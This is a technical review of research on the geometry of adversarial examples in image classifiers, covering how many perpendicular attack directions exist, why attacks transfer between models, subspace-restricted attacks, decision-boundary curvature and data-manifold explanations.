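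Another likely cause is that GAAS clips its perturbations to the valid pixel range after making them perpendicular. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped vectors was still exactly perpendicular. They conclude that the published dimension counts rest on ill-defined subspaces. Even a tiny change in angle would fail this test, but clipping can cause large changes on MNIST. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues note that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST digit are exactly 0 or 1. On an all-black image, clipping two random perpendicular perturbations reduces the angle between them to about 71 degrees. The clipped vectors probably still span many dimensions, but the lemma's limit no longer applies.

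The 99% success rate for random points makes more sense if they were mixtures of the successful directions with only positive weights, although the paper describes them simply as random perturbations in the spanned space. A subspace that contains a direction u also contains −u, which points away from the boundary if u points towards it. With one flat boundary and 44 directions at the lemma's limit, only about one in six points drawn evenly from the sphere in the spanned space would succeed. In the same flat model, any mixture of successful directions with positive weights also succeeds. Most such mixtures are much closer to the gradient than the directions they combine, so they would transfer to the target about as often as the gradient does. The measured rates fit this explanation. The gradient direction transferred in 94% of cases for the fully connected pair and 69% for the convolutional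 pair, compared with 89% and 63% for the random points.

Other ways of searching found far fewer directions. One method took the best direction under a second-order approximation of the loss, then looked for the best direction perpendicular to it. It found one direction per digit on average. A single flat boundary would produce this result, because every direction perpendicular to w runs parallel to the boundary. GAAS finds more directions because it spreads them around w and never uses w unless there is room for only one. Another method, which searched only the region around x where the network is exactly linear, found 2.58 directions on average.

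Tramèr and colleagues also tested non-image data from DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors. They described each app by 1,000 yes-or-no features and let each perturbation flip at most ten. Perturbations that share no flipped features are perpendicular. They found an average of 42 successful perpendicular perturbations per app, of which 22 transferred to a second network. Flipping ten random features caused no extra errors. They did not check that every altered app would still work as malware.

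### Why the same directions fool different models

The models must have learned similar boundaries for adversarial examples to transfer between them. High dimension alone can't explain the transfer, because two unrelated 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost certainly meet only at zero.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this by moving away from each test input in a straight line and recording where different models changed their label. They compared a neural network with two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine. For most pairs of models, the two decision boundaries were closer to each other than to the input, even along random directions. Along one neural network's adversarial directions, its boundary was on average 1.64 from the input, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. When the second network had undergone adversarial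 training, the gap was 0.63. A perturbation of length 2.3, less than half the budget of 5, would therefore typically fool both.

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that all linear classifiers that label the training points correctly must share some adversarial directions. One such direction is perpendicular to the boundary of the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. This direction runs from a weighted average of training points in one class to a weighted average of training points in the other. Any linear classifier that labels all the training points correctly must put these two averages on opposite sides of its boundary, so moving in this direction always pushes its score towards the second class. Moving far enough from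 any training point of the first class therefore fools every such classifier.

They extend the result to linear classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data, where a shared direction works for most of the points with high probability. They also prove a version for two-layer ReLU networks whose final weights are never negative. The shared direction for those networks also fools linear classifiers, but a direction shared by linear classifiers may not fool the networks. The theorems don't limit the size of the perturbation, so it may have to be large. They also don't imply that a model's own worst direction transfers to other models.

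An experiment by Tramèr and colleagues shows that two models can both be vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed the images so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic classifier can use this difference because it can multiply the two pixels, but a linear one can't. Both models were still easy to fool, the linear one with ordinary gradient perturbations and the quadratic one with changes to the two central pixels, but neither attack transferred to the other model.

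### Perpendicular directions under l-infinity

The lemma's rotation doesn't work for an l-infinity budget, because rotating a corner of the cube usually moves it off the cube. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues solved this with regular Hadamard matrices. These are square grids of +1s and −1s whose k rows are perpendicular and each add up to √k. The smallest useful one has four rows:

(−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, 1, 1, −1)

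Each of the four rows gives one perturbation when it is repeated to cover all the pixels and each entry is multiplied by ε and by the sign of the gradient at that pixel. Every perturbation changes each pixel by the full ε and matches the sign direction at three quarters of the pixels. With k rows, the fraction of pixels that match is ½(1 + 1/√k), which is 55% for k = 100.

If the pixels are first shuffled at random, each perturbation's expected first-order gain is 1/√k of the gain from the sign direction. So the number of directions again grows as the square of the ratio of the budget to the boundary distance, with both measured in l-infinity. This holds only on average, because a few pixels with large gradients can make some perturbations much weaker than others. The known matrices also limit k to values such as 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100.

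They applied the construction to 500 ImageNet photographs. They used budgets of 4, 10 and 16 steps out of 256 and looked for at most 100 directions per photograph. On Inception v3, a network trained in the ordinary way, they found more than 50 directions for 30% of the photographs.

On a version of Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks, GAAS found no successful directions for about 80% of the photographs at the two larger budgets, and at least 90 for most of the rest. The zeros are misleading because the training had caused gradient masking. Adding a small random step before the one-step attack raised the network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. GAAS also follows the gradient, so it fails for the same reason.

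Their proposed defence, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. After this training, only a small fraction of photographs had many gradient-aligned adversarial directions, but stronger attacks with full access to the network succeeded about as often as before. A lower GAAS count can therefore mean that the gradient is less useful to the attacker, even though the network is not much safer.

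### Counts on later networks

Paiton and colleagues used a slower method that doesn't depend on the gradient at the clean input. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They kept every perturbed image within the valid pixel range during the search, so they didn't need to clip afterwards.

They found 50 perpendicular directions for all 100 CIFAR-10 images in the test, and stopped there. The true number could be much higher. These directions had no fixed budget, but the accuracies that they report at different budgets show how many images had at least one or at least ten:

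| l2 budget | Ordinary training: at least 1 | Ordinary training: at least 10 | Adversarial training: at least 1 | Adversarial training: at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

At the usual budget of 0.5, every image had at least ten perpendicular successful directions in the ordinarily trained network. In the adversarially trained network, only 4% of images had at least ten, and 28% had at least one.

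These counts also show that a single flat boundary is too simple a model for CIFAR-10 networks. The search starts with the worst direction it can find, and with one flat boundary it would find no others after that. It finds dozens more, so the boundary must curve or there must be other boundaries nearby.

On MNIST, the same method found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Paiton and colleagues think the search was harder there because digit images lie close to the limits of the pixel range. The count therefore depends on the search and the pixel limits as well as the network.

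### A count is not a size

With one flat boundary, the count is (ε/γ)², so it contains the same information as the boundary distance γ. Doubling the budget quadruples the count, but at small budgets the share of successful directions grows much faster.

For a real network, the number of directions found is a lower bound on how many dimensions the successful perturbations span. A high count rules out a classifier that fails only in a thin spike around one direction, but it does not measure how wide the region is around each direction. Twenty-five very narrow caps with perpendicular centres would give the same count as the single wide cap at 5γ, while covering far less of the sphere.

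### Measuring dimension around an adversarial example

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is sometimes presented as another way to measure the dimension of adversarial regions. It is estimated from the distribution of distances between an adversarial example, rather than the clean input, and nearby data points.

The idea comes from how volume grows. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a three-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 8. In m dimensions the factor is 2^m, so the growth rate reveals m. LID uses the probability F(r) that a random data point lies within distance r, in place of volume:

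LID = the limit of r · F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero.

If F(r), the probability that a data point lies within distance r of the input, is proportional to r^m, the local intrinsic dimensionality is m. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, as −1 divided by the average of ln(r_i/r_k). Four neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 give an estimate of 1.1, while distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8. The second estimate is higher because in high dimensions most neighbours are nearly as far away as the furthest one.

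Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a higher LID than normal images. Normal images lie close to a surface with relatively few dimensions, whereas an adversarial example lies just off it and may have neighbours from several such surfaces. They measured LID in the layers of a network, using batches of as few as 100 normal images, and found significantly higher values for adversarial examples. A detector trained on these values generally outperformed earlier ones against five attacks on three datasets. However, they ran the attacks with default settings and left it to future work to vary the attack confidence, which is how strongly the network favours the wrong label.

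Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested such variations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that LID had limitations when the attack's confidence varied and was ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network. The second result is especially problematic for a measure of adversarial regions, because a transferred example that fools the network is in that network's adversarial region too.

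A more basic problem with reading LID as the dimension of an adversarial region is that the neighbours in the estimate are normal images, not other misclassified points. A high value means that normal data surround the example in an unusual way, which may help to detect it, but LID does not measure how many directions from the clean input succeed.

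## What if the attacker can use only some of the directions?

An attacker may be able to change an input in only some directions, for example because they control only a few of a system's sensors or can alter only part of an image. Their perturbations must then lie in an m-dimensional subspace V, which consists of all combinations of m independent directions. The attacker can use any direction when m = d, but can only move back and forth along a single line when m = 1. If that line is chosen at random, the attack is little different from adding random noise.

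Attacks in a random subspace lie between these two cases because the attacker can't choose the subspace but can search it for the best perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* calls this semi-random noise and proves that, under l2, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times the boundary distance γ.

### Projecting the worst direction

For a flat boundary, the result follows from the projection of the worst direction w onto the subspace:

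1. A perturbation δ crosses the boundary if its component along w, which is δ·w, is at least γ.
2. Split w into a part w_V that lies in V and a part perpendicular to V. Since δ lies in V, the perpendicular part adds nothing to δ·w.
3. The best δ therefore points along w_V, and it needs a length of γ/‖w_V‖.
4. Keeping w fixed and drawing V at random is equivalent to keeping V fixed and drawing w at random. So let V be the first m coordinates. The squares of w's d components add up to one, so m of them add up to about m/d, and ‖w_V‖ is about √(m/d).

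The required length is therefore about γ√(d/m). An attacker with 1% of the dimensions (m = 0.01d) needs a perturbation of about 10γ.

For a CIFAR-10 image, 1% of the dimensions is about 31. A single random direction succeeds at 10γ about once in 70 million tries, but an attacker who can search a random 31-dimensional subspace succeeds at 10γ about half the time and at 12γ about 90% of the time.

The required perturbation length varies with the subspace drawn, but only slightly when m is large. For a single flat boundary and m of at least 250, the theorem guarantees that this length is between 0.89 and 1.14 times γ√(d/m) with probability at least 90%. The range is much wider for m = 1, because the length then depends on a single random component.

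### How flat the boundary has to be

An attacker restricted to a small subspace has to move the input much further than γ, and almost all of that movement is perpendicular to the worst direction. A boundary that looks flat near the worst direction may curve away over that distance, so the theorem for nonlinear classifiers requires a limit on curvature.

*Robustness of classifiers* defines curvature by fitting balls against the boundary. At each boundary point, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side of it, and do the same for the other side. If R is the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary, the curvature is κ = 1/R. A flat boundary has room for infinitely large balls, so its curvature is zero. The condition is

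κγ ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d),

where ζ is a correction for the random choice of subspace and is close to 1 when m is large. The radius R must then be at least about 5(d/m)γ, or 500γ for m = 0.01d. Over the distance that the attacker travels, a boundary with this radius recedes by only about a tenth of γ. Under this condition, the smallest successful perturbation is between 0.875 and 1.45 times γ√(d/m), apart from the same kind of correction.

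Some condition like this is necessary. If the wrong class fills only a ball of radius below about 2(d/m)γ, a typical random subspace misses the ball completely, and no budget is large enough for an attack within that subspace to succeed.

The condition applies separately to the boundary between the correct class and each nearby competing class, because the overall boundary has sharp corners where three classes meet, even for a linear classifier.

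Measuring R for a deep network is difficult, so the evidence for the condition is indirect. In two-dimensional slices through three networks, each slice containing the worst direction and a random one, the boundaries were nearly flat except at such corners. But slices in random directions may miss the most curved parts. Paiton and colleagues found notably less curvature in random subspaces than in those built from adversarial directions. Real boundaries may therefore break the strict condition, which depends on the most curved point anywhere, and still look flat to an attacker restricted to a random subspace.

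### Measurements on deep networks

The same paper tested the formula on four image classifiers. For each of 1,000 images, the experimenters drew a random subspace, searched for the smallest successful perturbation in it, and divided that perturbation's length by γ√(d/m). A ratio of 1 means the formula was exactly right. The table gives the mean ratio and its standard deviation.

| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
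|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

On average, the formula was off by at most 10%. The large spread for MNIST is expected, because 1% of 784 coordinates is only about eight dimensions. If the boundary were flat, choosing an eight-dimensional subspace at random would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.33. For ImageNet, the random choice of subspace would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so most of the measured spread there must have another cause, such as curvature or an imperfect search.

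The formula is more reliable than the cap formula is at small budgets, because a 10% error in γ changes its prediction by only 10%.

The four networks are early designs without adversarial training. The formula may well hold for adversarially trained networks too, since Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter.

One demonstration used a subspace that was not fully random, made up of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image. The formula predicts that changing the label within this subspace takes a perturbation of size about 15γ. The resulting perturbation was invisible, and the classifier labelled the altered picture a pineapple.

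### From smallest perturbations to success rates

The theorem covers only the smallest successful perturbation under the l2 norm. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) instead fixed the budget and measured how often PGD succeeded under several norms. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

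In most tests, Godfrey and colleagues let the attacker change m randomly chosen pixel values, with a new choice for every image. They also drew subspaces uniformly from all possible orientations, but only for MNIST under l2, and the results were similar. They had to adjust PGD's step size because some standard step sizes left the attack well short of its full perturbation budget. Without this adjustment, the results of a badly tuned attack could have been mistaken for an effect of dimension.

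For each m, they plotted the success rate against the budget ε. The curves for different m had nearly the same shape but were stretched horizontally. For l2 and l-infinity, they lined up when plotted against

ε · (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

An attacker who can use only m of the d dimensions, with budget ε, succeeds about as often as an unrestricted attacker with the smaller budget ε(m/d)^(1/q). Suppose an attacker controls 50 of the 500 readings a system receives, and these 50 are typical of the rest. To estimate the risk, someone can run an ordinary attack on all 500 readings and measure its success rate at 32% of the attacker's budget for l2, or at 10% for l-infinity.

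Godfrey and colleagues also report that the success rate dropped significantly only when m/d fell below about 10%, but the scaling law has no special point there. Under l-infinity, keeping a tenth of the pixels has the same effect as keeping all of them and cutting the budget to a tenth, so the attack still succeeds only if the original budget was at least ten times the minimum needed. The 10% figure therefore probably reflects how easily these undefended networks fail at the budgets tested, and a more robust network could have a higher threshold.

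Their success rates count images that the network got wrong before any attack as successes. The ResNet50 was about 73% accurate, so its curves start at an error rate of roughly 27%.

### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent comes from applying the dual-norm rule to a linear classifier. The distance to a flat boundary is the correct label's lead divided by ‖g‖q, where g is the gradient. If the attacker can change only m pixels, only those m entries of g count. The sum of |gᵢ|^q over m random pixels is, on average, m/d of the sum over all d pixels. The norm is the q-th root of this sum, so it is multiplied by about (m/d)^(1/q), and the required budget is multiplied by about (d/m)^(1/q).

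For l2, q is 2, which gives the factor of √(d/m) from the earlier theorem. For l-infinity, q is 1, and the required budget grows by a factor of d/m. For example, if the gradient over three pixels is (2, −0.5, 0.1), an l-infinity attacker who can change all three pixels gains 2.6ε. An attacker limited to one random pixel gains 2ε, 0.5ε or 0.1ε, which averages to a third of 2.6ε.

Losing pixels hurts the attacker more under l-infinity because the budget limits each pixel separately. An attacker who loses 99% of the pixels loses 99% of the gain and can't make up for it elsewhere. Under l2, the attacker can use the freed budget to change the remaining pixels more. The table gives the factor by which the budget has to grow. Its l1 column assumes a CIFAR-10 image and a gradient with normally distributed entries.

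| Share of pixels available | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 10 | 100 |

The l-infinity column applies to random pixels, not to all random subspaces. The derivation by Godfrey and colleagues assumes that the l-infinity norm works the same way inside the subspace as in the full space, which is true for a set of pixels but not for most tilted subspaces. A direction in a tilted subspace usually changes every pixel a little, and an l-infinity budget allows that. With a linear classifier and a normally distributed gradient, an attacker limited to a tilted subspace with 1% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would need about 8 to 30 times the full-space budget, compared with 100 times for random pixels.

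### Why l1 is different

For p = 1, 1/q is zero, so the scaling factor (m/d)^0 is always 1. The law therefore predicts that losing pixels does not make the attack any harder. This is nearly true when m is a large fraction of d, but it fails for small m.

An attacker limited to a random 1% of the pixels usually can't change the one with the largest gradient entry, where the best l1 attack concentrates its perturbation. But the largest entry among the available pixels is often not much smaller. How much this restriction weakens the attack depends on how quickly the largest entries fall off, so no single power of m/d can describe the effect for every gradient. Godfrey and colleagues estimated it by assuming normally distributed entries and comparing the expected maximum of m draws with that of d draws. On MNIST, this correction improved the match for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected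 for medium-sized ones.

Their l1 measurements are also less reliable. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate fell at the largest budgets. With a perfect attack it could not fall, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. They suspected that their version of PGD was the cause. An alternative that changed only the pixel with the largest gradient entry at each step did no better, and it failed on ImageNet. One likely reason is that their attacks took 16 steps, so the alternative could change at most 16 pixel values.

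### Are larger inputs easier to attack?

The scaling law compares subspaces of the same network's input space. It does not show whether networks that take larger images are more vulnerable, because a network trained on larger images has different gradients.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this by shrinking the same images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Their three datasets were VegSeed (vegetable seeds), Food-30 (dishes) and ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which AI image generator made a picture. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of dataset, image size, architecture (four in all) and training method (ordinary training or one of three defences). They then attacked each network with a form of PGD that stops as soon as the label changes, and recorded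 the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as images get larger. The table shows results for the most robust network at the smallest and largest image sizes. Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of coordinates and taking the square root gives the l2 lengths.

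| From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels | VegSeed | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared change | 6.7 × 10^-4 to 4.3 × 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-4 to 5.7 × 10^-5 | 7.1 × 10^-5 to 3.3 × 10^-6 |
| l2 length | 2.9 to 4.6 | 2.0 to 5.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Extra length for a chosen class, average | 1.95× to 1.5× | 1.9× to 1.6× | 1.9× to 2.0× |
| Extra length for a chosen class, hardest | 2.5× to 1.8× | 2.3× to 2.1× | 2.5× to 2.5× |

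Whether the larger images are easier to attack depends on the measure. For the most robust networks, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 to 22 at the largest size, so the larger images were more vulnerable in terms of visible changes to individual pixels. But the number of coordinates rose by a factor of 39, so the total l2 length grew and these networks were harder to attack under a fixed l2 budget. For two of the four undefended ResynthDB networks, the total length also fell.

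The last two rows compare untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong label, with targeted attacks, which have to produce a particular one. Averaged over the possible targets, targeted attacks needed at most about twice the length of untargeted ones, and the hardest target class needed about two and a half times the length. The extra length shrank as images got larger on VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell at first but was as high at the largest size as at the smallest.

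Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the extra perturbation a targeted attack needs, relative to an untargeted one, shrinks toward zero as the number of dimensions grows, if every class keeps at least a fixed share of the space of possible images. In a high-dimensional cube, any region with a fixed share of the volume lies within a small distance per pixel of almost every point. However, the points in this cube are all the possible grids of pixel values, and photographs make up a vanishing part of them.

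The proof fills this gap by assuming that no class is packed too densely into a small volume, but the paper's own measurements contradict that assumption. The volume of a box fitted around the images of each class shrank at least exponentially as the images grew. With these volumes, the corresponding lower bound on the success probability of untargeted attacks was negative, so it guaranteed nothing. The targeted bound depends on the same assumption. The experiments therefore support the claim that choosing the class makes an attack modestly harder, but the theorem does not explain why. The experiments also do not show whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks.

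### Chosen subspaces can be far more dangerous

Both √(d/m) and the law of Godfrey and colleagues describe typical random subspaces. For a flat boundary, the shortest successful perturbation within a particular subspace V has length γ/‖w_V‖, which can be anything from γ upwards. It is γ, the same as for an unrestricted attacker, even if V is only a single line, provided that line contains w. An attacker who can use 3,071 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image cannot cross the boundary at all if the missing dimension is w.

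*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) extends this idea to nonlinear classifiers with two classes. The paper proves lower bounds on the fraction of inputs that an attack in a given subspace can fool. The bounds depend on how close the inputs are to the decision boundary and on how much of the gradient's direction lies in the subspace. The subspace's dimension m matters only through this alignment, which is about √(m/d) for a random subspace of a d-dimensional input space.

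Testing random subspaces almost never finds the dangerous ones. With a flat boundary, fewer than one in a trillion random 31-dimensional subspaces of a CIFAR-10 image would halve the typical perturbation length needed, from 10γ to 5γ. But an attacker can choose the subspace deliberately. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricted an attack on ImageNet photographs to slowly varying patterns, which left 1/64 of the dimensions. The attack still succeeded on every image, with a mean squared change 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. Its perturbations were therefore about 1.6 times as long, whereas a random subspace of the same size would require perturbations 8 times as long.

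Restricting an attack to smooth patterns helps because of the patterns chosen, not because there are fewer dimensions to search. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared attacks limited to equal numbers of wave patterns of different kinds. On ImageNet, smooth patterns always beat a random selection. They gave no such benefit on CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies.

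An attacker who knows the network's gradients can do better still. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a network is linear near an input, the smallest successful perturbation lies in the subspace spanned by the gradients of its class scores. For a CIFAR-10 network, this subspace has at most 10 dimensions. An attacker restricted to it needs no larger a perturbation than an unrestricted attacker, whereas one restricted to a random 10-dimensional subspace would need a perturbation about 17.5 times as long.

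## Which directions reach the boundary soonest, and why?

If a clean input had a single flat boundary nearby, the directions closest to the worst direction w would reach it soonest. Real networks are more complicated, as Paiton and colleagues showed by finding 50 perpendicular directions around each CIFAR-10 image. They also measured the distance to the boundary along those directions and between them.

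### Distances along perpendicular directions

They used two designs of network, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and compared an ordinarily trained version of each with an adversarially trained one. To find each new perpendicular perturbation δ, their program minimised

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖.

Here L is the loss for the correct label, so the first term shrinks as the network gives that label less probability. The second term penalises long perturbations, and the program adjusted that term's weight, κ, as it ran. A better search might find shorter perturbations, so the measured distances are upper limits.

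For each of the two versions of ResNet-50, the table shows the percentage of images with at least a given number of perpendicular directions that reach the boundary within a given l2 distance.

| Perpendicular directions | Ordinary training, within 0.1 | Ordinary training, within 0.25 | Adversarial training, within 1 | Adversarial training, within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 98% | 60% | 97% |
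| 2 | 34% | 95% | 40% | 94% |
| 3 | 26% | 94% | 35% | 88% |
| 5 | 17% | 92% | 28% | 85% |
| 10 | 12% | 89% | 19% | 81% |

The distance to the boundary rises quickly over the first few directions, then more slowly. In the ordinarily trained network, the median boundary distance γ is above 0.1, and most images have ten perpendicular directions that reach the boundary within 0.25, which is less than 2.5 times that median. A single flat boundary would allow only six within 2.5γ, even if the directions were spread around w as favourably as possible.

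The adversarially trained network shows a similar pattern at roughly eight times the distance. Its perturbations become noticeable at about the 20th direction, while those for the ordinary network become noticeable only beyond the 50th. The two architectures gave similar results when trained the same way, so the training method mattered much more.

### Distances between those directions

The boundary could be close along 50 separate directions and far away in the directions between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues treated the directions they had found as the axes of a subspace, drew 100 random directions within it, and searched for the boundary along each one. They repeated this each time they added an axis.

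The average distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of axes. For one image, the mean distance over random directions in the 50-dimensional subspace was 0.093, less than a fifth of the usual l2 budget. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between the axes than along them. This happened less in adversarially trained networks, where the distance varied less across directions. All these averages are somewhat too low because they exclude directions that left the valid pixel range before reaching the boundary.

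These results count against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or thin spikes. They are also another reason to rule out a single flat boundary, which at most half of all directions can reach. In the adversarially trained network, at least 60% of the sampled directions reached a boundary within the valid pixel range, so there must be boundaries on more than one side of the image.

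Different directions from an image can lead to different wrong classes. Paiton and colleagues recorded the wrong label each direction produced and calculated the entropy of the labels, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and rises as the directions spread more evenly over classes. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50 (for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98) and for six of the ten on the larger network. An adversarially trained network is harder to fool, but the errors nearest to an image are usually more varied.

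### How curvature brings the boundary closer

A single boundary can also be close in several perpendicular directions if it curves around the input. Take a two-dimensional slice that contains w, and suppose that the boundary in this slice is an arc of radius R that curls around x and comes within γ of it. The centre of the arc is then R − γ behind x. By Pythagoras, a direction perpendicular to w meets the arc at distance

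t = √(R² − (R − γ)²) = γ√(2R/γ − 1).

Suppose the nearest boundary point is a distance γ from the input x, and the boundary curves toward x in an arc of radius R. If R is 2.5γ, the boundary is 2γ away in a direction perpendicular to the shortest path, and if R is 50γ, it is about 10γ away. If the boundary is flat or bends away from x, the perpendicular direction never reaches it. R can't be smaller than γ, because another point on the arc would then be less than γ from x.

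At any point on a boundary in d dimensions, d − 1 principal curvatures describe how sharply the boundary bends along a set of perpendicular directions. Each is one divided by the radius of the best-fitting arc, positive if the boundary curves around x and negative if it bends away. Paiton and colleagues measured these curvatures at boundary points near 50 images. They trained networks with smooth units because the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces.

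Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, and their average was negative in the ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training flattened the boundary most near the images.

A boundary can bend away from x on average and still be close in many directions. Similarly, in a room whose walls all bulge inwards, each wall bends away from someone standing in the middle, but there is a wall on every side.

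### Curved directions that many images share

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN (*Classification regions of deep neural networks*, 2017). The boundary near the 1,000 images they examined was almost flat along most principal directions and strongly curved along a few, with more negative curvature than positive.

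Paiton and colleagues criticise the curvature formulas in several earlier papers. One of these formulas, which Fawzi and colleagues also print, omits the step that scales the gradient to length one. If the original code did scale it, the effect on the results is small. Paiton and colleagues tested a version with the scaling on spheres of known curvature, and its errors exactly match those that one spurious zero among the curvatures would produce.

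Fawzi and colleagues then asked whether the boundary curves in the same directions near different images. They collected the directions in which it curved most near 100 training images and extracted the 200 perpendicular directions that best summarised them. Near 1,000 unseen images, the boundary was also much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones.

They also measured how much of various perturbations lies in this 200-dimensional subspace. The table gives the length of each perturbation's projection onto the subspace as a fraction of the perturbation's length.

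| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Small shift of the picture (approximate) | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Squaring these fractions gives the share of the squared length that lies in the subspace. For LeNet, that share is 41% for an adversarial perturbation, about six times the share for random noise, but only 1% for the difference between two images. LeNet also made far more errors when noise lay inside the subspace than when it was perpendicular to it. Still, more than half of each adversarial perturbation's squared length lies outside the subspace, so the shared directions are only part of the explanation.

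The shared directions help explain universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network when added to most images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that these patterns lie mostly within the subspace of shared curved directions. They caution that curvature alone does not make a boundary easy to reach, since a strongly curved boundary can be far away. In trained networks, however, strong curvature and a nearby boundary tend to occur together. Penalising curvature during ordinary training makes a network about as robust as adversarial training does, which suggests that the link is not a coincidence.

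### Do these directions lead away from the data?

One explanation assumes that real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Photographs of a cat differ in pose, lighting and so on, but they vary in far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. They would then lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, often called the data manifold. Because almost no training images lie away from this surface, the boundary could pass very close to it without causing errors on ordinary images.

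Khoury and Hadfield-Menell develop this account mathematically in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018). If the surface has k dimensions and the input space has d, there are d − k perpendicular directions, called normal directions, that lead straight off the surface. The number d − k is the surface's codimension. They argue that a high codimension gives an attacker many ways to leave the surface.

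They also prove that adversarial training has trouble covering the space near the surface. Suppose the surface is flat and two-dimensional, and training makes the network correct within an l2 ball of radius ε around one training image. In d dimensions, the ball covers a disc of the surface but only 2/d of the volume within ε of that disc in the normal directions. For d = 3,072, this is 0.065%. The theorem does not assume that networks are correct outside such balls, though in practice they may be.

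Their direct evidence about directions comes from artificial data. They placed two concentric circles, one for each class, in spaces of increasing dimension, attacked the trained networks with FGSM, and measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal directions. The last column gives the share expected for random directions, calculated from the geometry of the sphere.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10 degrees of normal | Random directions within 10 degrees |
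|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

Only the first two rows show a clear preference for normal directions. With 500 normal directions and one along the circle, nearly every random direction is close to normal, and the attack's perturbations were slightly farther from normal than random directions are.

Results on concentric circles also can't distinguish this account from its main rival. The shortest route from one circle to the other is along the radius, which is a normal direction, so even a perfect classifier would be most vulnerable in that direction. The 88% in the first row may show only that the attack moved the points towards the other class.

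The experiments do support the weaker claim that high codimension creates an opportunity for error, and that whether a classifier makes the error depends on how it labels points off the surface. The networks became easier to fool as the codimension rose, even though the training points covered both circles densely. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified the same adversarial examples almost perfectly. This comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour classifier, because the attacks targeted the networks. On MNIST, an attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers did fool them.

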